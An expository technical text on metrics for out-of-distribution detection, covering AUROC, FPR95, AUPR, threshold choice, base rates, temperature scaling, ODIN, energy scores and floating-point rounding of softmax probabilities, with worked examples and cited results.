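Swapping the positive and negative labels does not change the AUROC if the score is also reversed, for example by negating the MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel justify this with the identity P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of a positive and E that of a negative before the swap. The order of each ID–OOD pair reverses along with the labels, so the same pairs count towards the AUROC. Reversing the labels but not the score changes the AUROC in the example from 0.75 to 0.25.

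FPR95 and AUPR do change. For FPR95, the detector must now flag at least 95 percent of the OOD inputs, which in the example means all four, including the one at 0.97. It then also flags the ID inputs at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, so the false positive rate is 75 percent instead of 50. For AUPR, the OOD inputs are first, second, fourth and seventh when ranked from lowest score to highest, so the average precision is 0.83. Papers that distinguish the two versions of AUPR call it AUPR-In when ID is the positive class and AUPR-Out when OOD is.

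| Positive class | Test set | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4 ID, 4 OOD | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| ID | 4 ID, 40 OOD | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| OOD | 4 ID, 4 OOD | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| OOD | 4 ID, 40 OOD | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The differences are just as large in published results. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95 both for CIFAR-10 against scenes and for film reviews against product reviews, but the AUPR-Out is 97 for the scenes and 60 for the product reviews. Much of that gap must come from the share of OOD inputs, which was 67 percent in the scenes test and only 11 percent in the reviews test.

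Papers often use the short names without specifying the version, or define them differently. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), "AUPR" means AUPR-In. In the results tables of *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it means AUPR-Out, although that paper treats ID inputs as positive for the AUROC.

Definitions of FPR95 are even less consistent. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector classifies as ID. *What Information Matters?* and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) define it as the share of ID inputs that the detector classifies as OOD. *GOLD* (2025), another paper on graphs, gives both definitions in the same paragraph. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark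 of medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but measures the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95 percent of the ID data correctly. Taken literally, this would make FPR95 5 percent for every detector, because the false positives would be the remaining ID inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues presumably mean the share of OOD inputs that the detector classifies as ID.

Some of these may be wording mistakes in papers that used the usual calculation. A reader can't tell without looking at the code, so it is unsafe to compare FPR95 values across papers just because they share a name. Of the three measures, the AUROC is the least prone to this problem.

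### The standard error

An AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate, and another sample of test inputs would give a slightly different value. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, the typical size of this variation. With A for the AUROC and n for the number of inputs of each kind,

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_ID − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_OOD − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_ID × n_OOD) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random ID inputs both score above one random OOD input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random ID input scores above two random OOD inputs. The formula needs them because the pairs are not independent: a single OOD input with a very high score spoils every pair it belongs to. Both can be estimated from the scores, but Hanley and McNeil also offer a shortcut that needs only the AUROC:

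Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The shortcut assumes that the scores follow negative exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that the other distributions they tried gave similar results, and that the shortcut is slightly conservative for areas of 0.8 or more.

For an AUROC of 0.85 from 40 inputs of each kind, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. The expression in square brackets is 0.1275 + 0.649 + 2.285 = 3.06. Dividing by 1,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.044. A rough 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.76 to 0.94. Treating the 1,600 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.009, about a fifth of the right value. When the true AUROC is close to 1, estimates do not spread evenly around it, and Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval.

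Image benchmarks are usually much larger. With 10,000 ID inputs, 10,000 OOD inputs and an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is only about 0.002. With 10,000 ID inputs but only 100 OOD inputs, it is about 0.009, and collecting more ID inputs would hardly reduce it.

Researchers who compare two detectors usually run both on the same inputs. An unusually hard sample then tends to lower both AUROCs together, so the standard error of their difference is smaller than it would be if the two AUROCs were independent. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), a follow-up to Hanley and McNeil's original paper, shows how to correct for this. Newer methods have partly replaced the original paper's formula. For example, the *roctab* command in the statistics program Stata uses a 1988 method by default and keeps Hanley and McNeil's as an option.

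All of these standard errors treat the classifier as fixed and cover only the random variation from sampling test inputs. With roughly 10,000 inputs of each kind, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for Hendrycks and Gimpel's first AUROC for CIFAR-10 against noise, but they raised that AUROC by 13 points by changing the network. Even retraining the same design from a different random start changes the scores, and measuring by how much requires training it several times.

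## What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

Someone who installs a detector has to choose a threshold, and they cannot work out from the AUROC alone which threshold to use or how many mistakes to expect.

### One threshold out of many

A deployed detector runs at one threshold, but the AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1. This average includes thresholds nobody would use, such as one that accepts 90 percent of OOD inputs.

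Suppose detector A scores half of the OOD inputs below every ID input and the other half just like ID inputs. Detector B scores half of the ID inputs above every OOD input and the other half just like OOD inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, because the ID input always scores higher in half of the ID-OOD pairs and is equally likely to score higher or lower in the rest. Yet A can accept every ID input and still reject half of the OOD inputs, while B can reject every OOD input only if it also rejects half of the ID inputs.

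The partial AUROC, which statisticians proposed for diagnostic tests in 1989, measures the area under only a chosen part of the curve. Over the thresholds that accept at least 90 percent of ID inputs, A rejects 52.5 percent of OOD inputs on average and B only 10 percent. Over the thresholds that accept at most 10 percent of OOD inputs, A accepts 10 percent of ID inputs on average and B 52.5 percent. The partial AUROC therefore distinguishes A from B, but which one scores higher depends on the range, so a researcher who has seen the curves can choose a range that favors either one. A simpler option is to report one point on the curve. The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of OOD inputs rejected when 5 percent of ID inputs are wrongly rejected, which is 100 percent minus FPR95.

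A detector with a high AUROC may rarely raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, with a fault that begins partway through the flight. Each detector's threshold was the most abnormal score it had given to a set of normal flights. For a fault that changed how the craft moves, the detector with the best AUROC (0.927) took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise the alarm. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.899, took 27 steps. The slower detector usually gave a faulty flight a more abnormal score than a normal flight at the same moment, which is what this AUROC measures, but the score stayed below the threshold until late in the flight. A quick alarm doesn't prove that a detector is good either. For a different fault, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.533, close to chance.

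### How rare unfamiliar inputs are

The AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of rejected inputs that are OOD does. Suppose a detector's threshold accepts 95 percent of ID inputs and 50 percent of OOD inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector rejects 495 ID inputs and 50 OOD inputs, so only about 9 percent of the rejected inputs are OOD. On a test set with 100 inputs of each kind, it would reject 5 ID inputs and 50 OOD inputs, and about 91 percent of the rejected inputs would be OOD. The AUROC is the same in both cases, about 0.88 if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance.

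With π for the share of inputs that are OOD, d for the share of OOD inputs rejected and a for the share of ID inputs rejected,

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, 57 percent of one detector's alarms would be correct. The figure would be 13 percent for an ensemble (a combination of several detectors) whose false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

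People who skip this calculation can badly misjudge a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. It averaged 95.5 percent on the two pools where 100 and 82 percent of the items were positive. On the third, where 10.5 percent were positive, it was only 18.3 percent, close to the 17.7 percent the formula predicted.

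The ratio d/a determines which of two detectors has the larger share of correct alarms, whatever the value of π. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for faulty citations, makes this point and adds that a highly ranked tool may still not be good enough. At a base rate of 2 percent, only 4 percent of the flags raised by the language model GPT-5.1 would be correct.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, d/a is 0.50/0.05 = 10. For half of the alarms to be right, d/a would have to be 99, which means rejecting about 0.5 percent of ID inputs while catching half of the OOD inputs. Lowering the threshold does not achieve this, because with the bell curves above, a threshold that rejects 0.5 percent of ID inputs catches only about 18 percent of OOD inputs, and about a quarter of the alarms are right.

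Users seldom know π for OOD inputs, since they don't know which inputs will arrive. But if a paper reports d and a at a stated threshold, they can at least try several values of π.

### What each mistake costs

A false alarm may cost a few seconds of someone's attention, while an OOD input that slips through may cost far more, or nothing at all. Take detectors A and B again, with 900 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs. Let a false alarm cost 1 and an accepted OOD input cost c, and give each detector its cheapest threshold:

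| Cost of accepting an OOD input | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 450 |
| 15 | 750 | 450 |

Suppose rejecting an ID input carries a penalty of 1 and accepting an OOD input carries a penalty of c. Detector A accepts all ID inputs and 50 OOD inputs, for a total penalty of 50c. Detector B rejects all OOD inputs and 450 ID inputs, for a total penalty of 450. A is better when c is below 9, and B is better when c is above 9. The choice can reverse because the two ROC curves cross.

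The detector with the lower cost can even have the lower AUROC. Suppose B scored only 40 percent of the ID inputs above every OOD input. Its AUROC would fall to 0.70 and its cost would rise to 540, but at c = 15 its cost would still be lower than A's.

Paplhám and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio is the best possible score whether a user weights the two errors or limits one of them; only the threshold changes. The ratio is the input's probability under the OOD distribution divided by its probability under the ID distribution. With 900 ID inputs, 100 OOD inputs and c = 15, the user should reject any input whose ratio exceeds 900/(100 × 15) = 0.6. No other score's ROC curve rises above the likelihood ratio's at any point, so if two detectors' curves cross, neither detector has the best score. Computing the ratio requires both distributions, but nobody knows the OOD distribution in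 advance.

AUROC leaves out some serious misses in object detection. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image, and each box gets an OOD score. If the detector overlooks an unfamiliar object, that object has no box and therefore no score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore questions whether AUROC and FPR95 are sufficient for this task, and adds measures from open-set object detection, such as precision on unknown objects.

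### A good order with bad probabilities

Because the AUROC depends only on order, it can stay high while the probabilities become useless. Here are the four digits and four noise images from the earlier MNIST example, with every score raised to the tenth power:

| | Top probabilities | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|
| digits | 0.9999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.97 | 0.999, 0.990, 0.980, 0.737 |
| noise | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.904, 0.599, 0.349, 0.107 |

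The digit still has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is unchanged. But if the classifier was right on 90 percent of the digits that scored 0.90, it is still right on 90 percent of them, though they now score 0.35.

A user who only wants to accept or reject inputs can lower the threshold from 0.96 to 0.66 and still accept the same five images. The problem is worse for a user who wants to calculate with the score. At c = 15, for instance, rejecting an input is the better choice when its probability of being OOD exceeds 1/16, and applying that rule requires an actual probability.

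Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking either. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* gives the example of a medical classifier that is right on 70 percent of the cases it calls malignant and 80 percent of those it calls benign. If every malignant prediction were given a probability of 0.7 and every benign one 0.8, the probabilities would match the frequencies but would no longer help distinguish correct malignant predictions from wrong ones.

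### A wide gap or a hair's breadth

Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score of 0.95 and every OOD input 0.05, while another gives 0.501 and 0.499. Both have an AUROC of 1. Almost any threshold works for the first detector, but the second needs one within a window 0.002 wide, and a slight change in the inputs could make that threshold stop separating the two groups.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that users should care about differences between detectors that AUROC leaves out. They simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors in three groups, with AUROCs of 100 percent in the first group, just over 95 percent in the second and almost 85 percent in the third. Within each group, the AUROCs matched to four decimal places. One detector in the first group had a clear gap between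 ID and OOD scores, while another worked only with a very precise threshold. One detector in the second group would be "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, yet it rejected many ID inputs when its threshold moved slightly one way and accepted many OOD inputs when it moved slightly the other way. In the third group, one detector spread its ID scores evenly over the whole range and still had the best AUPR-Out of the three.

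Their remedy is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1 that are higher for OOD inputs, so the MSP would go in as 1 − MSP. For each threshold, the tester plots the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so they call the areas under these two curves AUFPR and AUFNR, for false positives and false negatives:

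AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

Lower is better. The ideal detector gets 0, a random one 0.5 and the worst possible one 1.

The formula has a simpler form. An ID input with a score of 0.3 counts as rejected at every threshold up to 0.3, so on average the ID inputs contribute their mean score to the area. By the same reasoning, AUFNR is one minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. Therefore

AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score))

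The detector with the wide gap gets an AUTC of 0.05, and the one with the narrow gap gets 0.499, barely better than chance. The AUTC separates these two detectors, but it ignores how much the ID and OOD scores overlap. If one detector scores every ID input at 0.4 and every OOD input at 0.6, and another scores 40 percent of ID inputs and 60 percent of OOD inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, both have an AUTC of 0.40, although the first has an AUROC of 1 and the second only 0.60.

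Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the AUTC. For the digits and noise images, raising the MSP to the tenth power lowers the AUTC from 0.46 to 0.28 without changing the order of any pair. They also point out that the AUTC weights both errors equally, and suggest reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. The AUTC also rewards scores near 0 and 1, which may conflict with calibration.

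They then compared two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN uses an adjusted MSP, and SNGP is a network whose design preserves distances between inputs. The OOD sets were TinyImageNet (shrunken ImageNet photos), LSUN (photos of scenes) and SVHN. The last two columns show the percentage of OOD images accepted at two thresholds. The first accepts 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and the second is stricter and was tuned on CIFAR-100.

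| OOD data | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Accepted, 95% threshold | Accepted, CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.11 | 33.57 | 4.30 | 0.46 |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.38 | 26.42 | 14.11 | 3.19 |
| LSUN | ODIN | 97.89 | 35.21 | 11.40 | 1.88 |
| LSUN | SNGP | 99.09 | 16.13 | 5.02 | 0.89 |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.90 | 40.41 | 50.92 | 17.00 |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.06 | 18.32 | 4.95 | 0.77 |

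On TinyImageNet, ODIN has the better AUROC, but SNGP has the better AUTC because it gives CIFAR-10 images a mean score of about 0.03, against 0.45 for ODIN. At the 95 percent threshold, however, SNGP accepts more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN, so it is the worse choice for that dataset despite its better AUTC.

The AUTC might still be useful if it predicted how much worse a detector performs when the threshold moves. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that results shifted more between the two thresholds on datasets with a higher AUTC. This holds within each detector, but across all six rows the AUROC predicts the shift better. The change between the last two columns always gets smaller as the AUROC rises, whereas ODIN on TinyImageNet has the third-highest AUTC and the smallest change. This is only weak evidence against the AUTC, because there are just six rows and the two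 detectors' thresholds did not become stricter by the same amount.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether good separation leads to more robust detection. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) tested a similar idea on detectors of AI-written text. It measured the width of the range of thresholds that kept accuracy within one point of the best, and how much accuracy was lost by fixing the threshold in advance. Across 24 pairs of detector and benchmark, a wider range correlated with a smaller loss (−0.35), but the relation reversed within two of the four benchmarks. Nearly all of the loss came from one benchmark on which every detector had a narrow range. A narrow range may therefore be a warning sign, but the width was a poor guide for choosing between detectors on the same benchmark.

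### Setting a threshold without the OOD test set

A tester can use the OOD test inputs to choose a different threshold for each dataset, but the user of a deployed detector can't. With a threshold tuned to SVHN, ODIN accepts 18.5 percent of SVHN images and rejects the same share of CIFAR-10 images. With a threshold set to accept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, it accepts 50.9 percent of SVHN images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold from ID data or a separate OOD validation set and using it for every OOD test set.

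FPR95 satisfies this rule when ID is the positive class, because the threshold then depends only on ID scores. *In or Out?* (2023), *DAVIS* (2026) and *OpenOOD* all use this version. When OOD is the positive class, the tester needs OOD scores to set a threshold that catches 95 percent of the OOD examples, so the threshold changes with each new dataset. *OOD-RL-Bench* calculates FPR95 this way, although its alarm thresholds come from normal flights. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes setting the detector's working threshold from OOD test data too, so that it catches, for example, 95 percent of that data.

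*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes conformal calibration, which compares each new score with the scores of ID inputs held out from training. With 999 held-out scores, for example, the detector could reject a new input if fewer than 50 of them are as low or lower. A new ID input is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the chance of rejecting it is 5 percent on average. This guarantee fails if the ID inputs drift, and it does not limit the number of OOD inputs accepted. With a threshold that likewise accepted 95 percent of ID inputs, ODIN accepted from 4 to 51 percent of OOD inputs, depending on the dataset.

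An OOD validation set gives some information about that second error, but the threshold then depends on which set the user chooses. CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, so balancing the two errors on it led ODIN to reject 19.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The welding paper *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) avoids using OOD data by choosing the threshold that best separates the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. This is easy with labelled validation data, but the best threshold for catching errors may not be the best for detecting OOD inputs.

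Many newer detectors also have internal settings to tune, and the data used to tune them affects the AUROC itself. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that tuning on different OOD datasets changed FPR95 enough to reorder the detectors. They propose leaving some classes out of the training data, training a network on the rest and tuning on the left-out classes, averaging over several random choices of which classes to leave out. The MSP has no internal settings, but the same method could be used to set its threshold, though this would require training extra networks.

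Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector's AUROC rises when it is fitted on images from the OOD test dataset. On CIFAR-100, a linear score fitted to the classifier's features reached an AUROC of 94.5 when the fitting data included other images from the OOD test dataset. When they fitted it only on other OOD datasets, the AUROC fell to 74.7, below the 80.8 of a score that needed no fitting. Most of the apparent performance had come from recognising a particular dataset. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the AUROC in this way.

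## How temperature, rounding and the choice of score change the ranking

Researchers often tune the temperature, a positive number T by which they divide every logit before the softmax. Changing T doesn't change the predicted classes, but it can change the AUROC. Computing a different score from the same logits, or the same score with fewer digits, can also change the AUROC.

### Two classes and three

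With two classes, let d be the lead of the higher logit over the lower one. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A larger lead gives a larger MSP at every temperature, so the temperature never reorders the inputs and the AUROC stays the same.

With more classes, the top logit has a separate lead dⱼ over each other class j, and

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T))

The temperature now affects how much each competitor counts, and two inputs can trade places:

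| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 0) | 0.881 | 0.554 |
| (10, 7, 7) | 0.909 | 0.477 |

The first input has one close competitor and one distant one, while the second has two at a moderate distance. At T = 1, the close competitor adds 0.135 to the first sum and the distant one adds almost nothing, while the two moderate competitors add a total of 0.100 to the second. At T = 5, the sums are 0.81 and 1.10, so the order reverses. The two inputs have equal MSPs at a temperature of about 1.45, and the first has the higher MSP at every temperature above that. If the first input were ID and the second OOD, a test set with only this pair would have an AUROC of 0 at T = 1 and 1 at T = 5.

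Many people know temperature scaling as a way to improve calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends a single temperature for all classes and notes that it does not affect accuracy, because each input's top class stays the same. The temperature can still change the ranking of inputs by MSP. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports its AURC, a measure based on that ranking, both before and after scaling.

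### Very low and very high temperatures

At a very low temperature, the term exp(−dⱼ/T) for the closest competitor is far larger than the others, because terms with a larger lead dⱼ shrink faster as T falls. The ranking then follows the gap between the top two logits. This gap is 2 for (10, 8, 0) and 3 for (10, 7, 7), so the second input ranks higher.

At a very high temperature, every dⱼ/T is close to zero, and exp(−dⱼ/T) is approximately 1 − dⱼ/T. With N classes and M for the top logit, the leads add up to N × (M − mean logit), which gives

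MSP ≈ (1/N) × (1 + (M − mean logit)/T)

The order therefore follows the top logit minus the mean of all the logits. This difference is 10 − 6 = 4 for the first input and 10 − 8 = 2 for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes, in which both a lower and a higher temperature change the order. The table adds a still lower temperature of 0.1:

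| Temperature | Image A | Image B | Image C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.896 | B, C, A |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |

Image A has the largest MSP at the usual temperature but ranks last at a temperature of 0.1, because its top two classes have close probabilities, 0.45 and 0.40 at the usual temperature.

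It is less clear how often this happens with real classifiers. Any pair of inputs whose order differs between the two limits must swap at some temperature. The two MSPs are equal only at isolated temperatures, but the inputs can stay swapped at every temperature beyond one of these, as in the first example. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues from the isolated temperatures that swaps affect a vanishingly small share of inputs, which does not follow.

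Changing the temperature also seems to reorder many inputs in practice. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10, then varied only the temperature. The average AUROC fell from 0.841 at T = 1 to 0.805 at T = 5 and 0.784 at T = 30. This AUROC was for error detection, and the score was the difference between the top two probabilities instead of the MSP. At high temperatures that difference follows the gap between the top two logits, so the experiment doesn't test the formula above. But the logits stayed the same, so the drop of almost six points means that many inputs changed places in the ranking.

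### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) made early use of the high-temperature limit in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their detector, ODIN, is the MSP with a temperature of up to 1,000 and a small adjustment to the input image.

They explain the benefit of a high temperature with a photo of a dog from CIFAR-10. Its logit for dog was close to the one for cat, a similar-looking class, but far above those for car and truck. An OOD image from TinyImageNet also had one large logit, but its other logits were close together. For example, the dog's logits might be (10, 8, 0) and the OOD image's (10, 7, 7). At ordinary temperatures, the high cat logit lowers the dog's MSP, and the large lead over the vehicles barely raises it. At a high temperature, every lead affects the MSP nearly in proportion to its size. In their tests, raising the temperature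 improved detection up to about 100 and made little difference beyond that.

The second change moves each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the MSP. Attacks on classifiers use the same calculation to lower the probability of the right class. The logarithm of the MSP rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes with respect to each pixel. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same MSP, so the adjustment widened the gap between them. This part of ODIN requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, so it can't be computed from the original logits alone.

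The original results include these AUROCs:

| Network | ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 76.6 | 77.8 |

In the first row, FPR95 fell from 34.7 to 4.3 percent, the paper's headline result. The last row comes closest to testing for new classes alone, since the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data come from the same collection. ODIN gained only about one point there.

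The large gains also depended on information that a user would not have. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and chose the temperature and ε that worked best on them. The temperatures are far higher than those used for calibration, as Salehi and colleagues point out, so calibrating a classifier with a temperature is not the same as applying ODIN.

### Entropy, maximum logit and energy

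Researchers also compute other scores from the logits z₁ to zₙ and the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Three common ones, written so that ID inputs should score higher, are

negative entropy = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

maximum logit = max zᵢ

energy score = log Σ exp(zᵢ)

The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy, a term borrowed from physics, as the negative of this score, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score. The operation on the right, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is called log-sum-exp.

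The MSP is related to two of these scores. With M for the maximum logit,

MSP = exp(M) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

and taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log MSP = M − log Σ exp(zᵢ)

The logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. For the cat photo with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 23.80, so the energy score is the logarithm of 23.80, or 3.17. The difference is 3 − 3.17 = −0.17, which is the logarithm of the MSP, 0.844.

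If every logit rises by a constant, M and the log-sum-exp both rise by that constant and the difference stays the same. The last column of this table shows the logits of the first column with 5 subtracted from each:

| Score | (10, 8, 0) | (10, 7, 7) | (5, 3, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.881 |
| negative entropy | −0.3658 | −0.3666 | −0.3658 |
| maximum logit | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| energy score | 10.127 | 10.095 | 5.127 |

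The first and last inputs have the same MSP and entropy but very different maximum logits and energy scores. The first two inputs have the same maximum logit, and the energy score ranks them in the opposite order to the MSP. This happens whenever two inputs have the same maximum logit, because the one with larger competing logits has a larger log-sum-exp and therefore a smaller MSP.

Entropy also reverses the order of the first two inputs, though by a very small margin. With two classes, it always ranks inputs the same way as the MSP, since both depend only on the larger probability. With more classes, it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but this may make little difference in practice. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared the two for error detection with one network on CIFAR-10 and found AUROCs of 0.9230 for MSP and 0.9233 for entropy.

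The energy score can also include a temperature, which makes it T × log Σ exp(zᵢ/T). When T is very low, this is close to the maximum logit. When T is very high, it is close to the mean logit plus a constant that is the same for every input, so the largest logit affects the ranking no more than any other. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 made their detector worse, whereas such temperatures had helped ODIN.

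### The overall level of the logits

Unlike the MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score depend on the overall level of the logits. The cat photo and an input with logits of −2, −4 and −5 have the same MSP, but their energy scores are 3.17 and −1.83.

Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is useful because both the maximum logit and the energy score tend to be higher on ID inputs. The log of the MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score, so part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs cancels. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have similar MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing the MSP with the energy score on the same CIFAR-10 classifier raised the average AUROC from 90.90 to 91.88 and cut the average FPR95 from 51 to 33 percent.

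The single pair of images makes the energy score look too good. On SVHN as a whole, the MSP had the higher AUROC (91.89 against 90.96), as it did on photos of textures. But the energy score had the better FPR95 on SVHN, so the two ROC curves must cross.

A more basic objection to the energy score is that training does not fix the overall level of the logits. The usual training loss is −log of the probability of the correct class, which does not depend on that level. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every input but different energy scores. Networks often produce higher levels on familiar inputs, but the loss does not guarantee this.

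This also weakens the claim by Liu and colleagues that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training distribution. Burapacheep and Li (2024) say in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* that many classifier scores can't be rigorously interpreted as densities. Yixuan Li co-wrote both papers and the ODIN paper. Their remedy is to train the network so that every input's feature vector has length 1 and each class forms a cluster around one direction. If the clusters have a particular bell-like shape and all classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp equals the logarithm of the density of the features, though not of the images themselves, up to a constant factor and a constant term.

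According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes get larger logits than others on ID data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, and the energy score mixes these class differences with information about the input. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

The level can also rank inputs in the wrong order. In one test in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), which used the language model LLaMA-7B with sentences from film reviews as the ID data, the MSP reached an AUROC of 0.905, while the energy score got 0.368, well below chance. Someone who has a classifier but no OOD data cannot tell in advance whether using the level will improve the ranking or worsen it, though it seems reasonable to trust the level more where people have already tested it on similar networks.

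### When the MSP is exactly 1

Computers store each number with a limited number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format can represent positive numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The largest MSPs cluster just below 1, where the format is coarse.

Standard software subtracts the top logit from all the logits before exponentiating, because exp(z) overflows the 32-bit format once z exceeds about 88. The top class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and a single competing class whose logit is d lower contributes exp(−d). If exp(−d) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, the sum rounds to 1, and so does the MSP.

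Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the lead at which this happens in three formats, and the same calculation gives it for the ordinary 16-bit format:

| Format | Half the step above 1 | Lead at which the MSP becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, with fewer digits and a wider range) | 2⁻⁸ | 5.5 |
| ordinary 16-bit | 2⁻¹¹ | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 16.6 |
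| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 36.7 |

When there are several other classes, their exponentials add up, so the top logit needs a larger lead for its softmax probability to round to 1. If 999 other classes all have the same logit, the lead must be larger than with one other class by log 999, or about 6.9, which brings it to about 23.5 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Suppose an ID input's top logit exceeds its only other logit by 25, and an OOD input's does so by 20. Their MSPs differ from 1 by about 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 64-bit arithmetic the ID input scores higher, but in 32-bit arithmetic both scores round to 1 and the pair gets half credit instead of full credit. Rounding can also raise the AUROC. If the two gaps were swapped, the tie would raise the pair's credit from zero to one half. Ties between two ID inputs have no effect, because the AUROC only compares ID inputs with OOD inputs.

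### The precision experiment

Jaeger and colleagues noticed this problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and the ranking by MSP became much worse. After going back to 32 bits, they found that many probabilities still rounded to 1, especially with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They compared it with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The table gives the share of test images whose MSP rounded to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the AUROC at three precisions, all in percent. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photos grouped into broader classes.

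| Network | Data | Rounded to 1 at 32 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
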